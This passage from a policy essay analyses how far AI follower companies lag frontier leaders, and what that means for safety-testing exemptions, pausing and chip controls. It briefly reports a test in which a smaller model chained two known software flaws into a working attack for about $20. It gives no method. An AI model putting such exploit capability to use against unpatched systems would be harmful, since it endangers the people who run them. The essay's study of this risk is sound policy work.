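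Lambert, the most prominent doubter of the alarm, wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence of harm. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

Within weeks, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October" made Lambert less confident. He still expects a costly change in how people maintain software rather than a collapse, and he points out that finding a flaw is only one step in a real attack. But he thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word.

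Lambert's evidence is also weak because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent four months finding and repairing flaws with a model of the same strength. If little happened in September, that head start may be one reason, so we can infer little about what a leak in April would have done. Nor can we conclude that GLM-5.3 caused the October wave, since defenders with strong models also disclose more flaws.

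Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. A blanket ban on strong open models would have removed that option. But defenders lose little if testing delays a release by a few weeks, so this is not a good argument for releasing models untested.

### Why a follower may notice too late

The other half of the condition is N, the time a follower takes to notice. A full exemption makes N longer, because it removes the tests that would reveal that the exemption should end.

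GLM-5.3 shows how fast this can happen. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai built it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 rather than training a new model from scratch. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 more than double the one CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, though part of the difference may come from how the two organisations ran the test. A regulator who looked at GLM-5.2 in June and exempted Z.ai until its next big training run would have missed GLM-5.3.

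Larger jumps are possible. Meta cut its lag from almost 19 months to less than five with one release. Before that release, judging by its lag, Meta seemed to have more than a year to prepare for any new threshold.

Measurement error adds to the problem, because a published lag of four months based on public tests is compatible with a true lag of anywhere from two to nine. A company that needs three months to notice and respond would have a month to spare if the true lag were four months, but would be a month late if it were two. The true lag is more likely to be longer than the published one than shorter, which favours the exemption on average. But underestimating the lag leads to a few weeks of unnecessary testing, while overestimating it can put a dangerous model on the internet for good. A cautious policy should therefore use the short end of the range.

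Followers could reduce these risks by still running a cheap screening test on every release, including fine-tuning-only updates, and postponing only the expensive studies. They could also start preparing safeguards when a leader announces that it has reached a threshold, which would have given Z.ai 131 days of notice before GLM-5.2 came out. This depends on leaders reporting promptly, and a leader may know about a capability for some time before announcing it.

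### Followers that stay far behind

The case for lighter policies is strongest for Mistral. With a lag of 13 to 16 months, it would reach OpenAI's High level in hacking between March and June 2027 and the Critical level between October 2027 and January 2028. It has time to copy safeguards that others have developed, and customers or attackers who want a stronger model can choose from many others.

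The threshold still matters for Mistral. A model that can break into a company network is dangerous regardless of what other models can do, which is the main reason for defining dangers in absolute terms. But the risk it adds also depends on how the world has changed since frontier models first had that ability. If software companies have fixed the flaws that 2026 models could find, a 2026-level model released in 2027 will do less damage.

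Old capabilities become harmless in this way only if people install the repairs. Kumari reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. It took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40. Such attacks work against anyone who has not updated, and a follower's model need not be new or especially strong to carry them out. Time probably reduces the risk more for browsers, which update themselves, than for hospital equipment or old office networks. It may help less in biology, where software updates cannot fix the weaknesses.

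A lag of more than a year justifies postponing expensive tests, but the exemption should depend on each new model's results rather than the company's reputation for being behind. Nvidia, for example, is far behind but has more than enough money and chips to catch up.

### How far can the leaders slow down?

Leaders use the same number to decide how long they can wait, because by Amodei's reasoning they can slow down only by as much as they lead. With a six-month lead, they could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year before the follower caught up. Either choice would delay the dangerous capabilities by six months.

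Today's lag is much shorter than the year or two Amodei would like. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he imagined a two-year lead, of which the United States might spend six months making its systems safe. The same share of today's lag, one quarter, would be one to two months. He therefore wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and on distillation, and eventually coordination between governments.

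The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The opinion piece draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. According to the piece, the model's way out of Subversion is for the follower to fear a catastrophe more, which cutting its chip supply does not achieve. This is a reason to share evidence about accidents with China. But a formal model can't settle how much time chip controls would add, and a freeze on followers' computing power could plausibly add several months.

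The calculation also assumes that a follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes this, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose the leaders work at half speed and the follower drops to three quarters of its usual pace. A six-month lead would then last two years instead of one, and the total delay would be a year. How much followers would slow down is unknown because we don't know how much of their progress comes from distillation. But if a Chinese company stole the weights of an American model, its lag behind that model would immediately fall to zero.

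Qian found no agreement in Washington on how large a lead is enough, and she worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. She thinks China could not use an American slowdown to take the lead, even with its often-cited hidden advantages in electricity, data and talent, because its companies would still lack advanced chips.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, draws the opposite lesson from the short lag. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. If the lead is that short, regulators also can't assume that the best followers will stay harmless for long.
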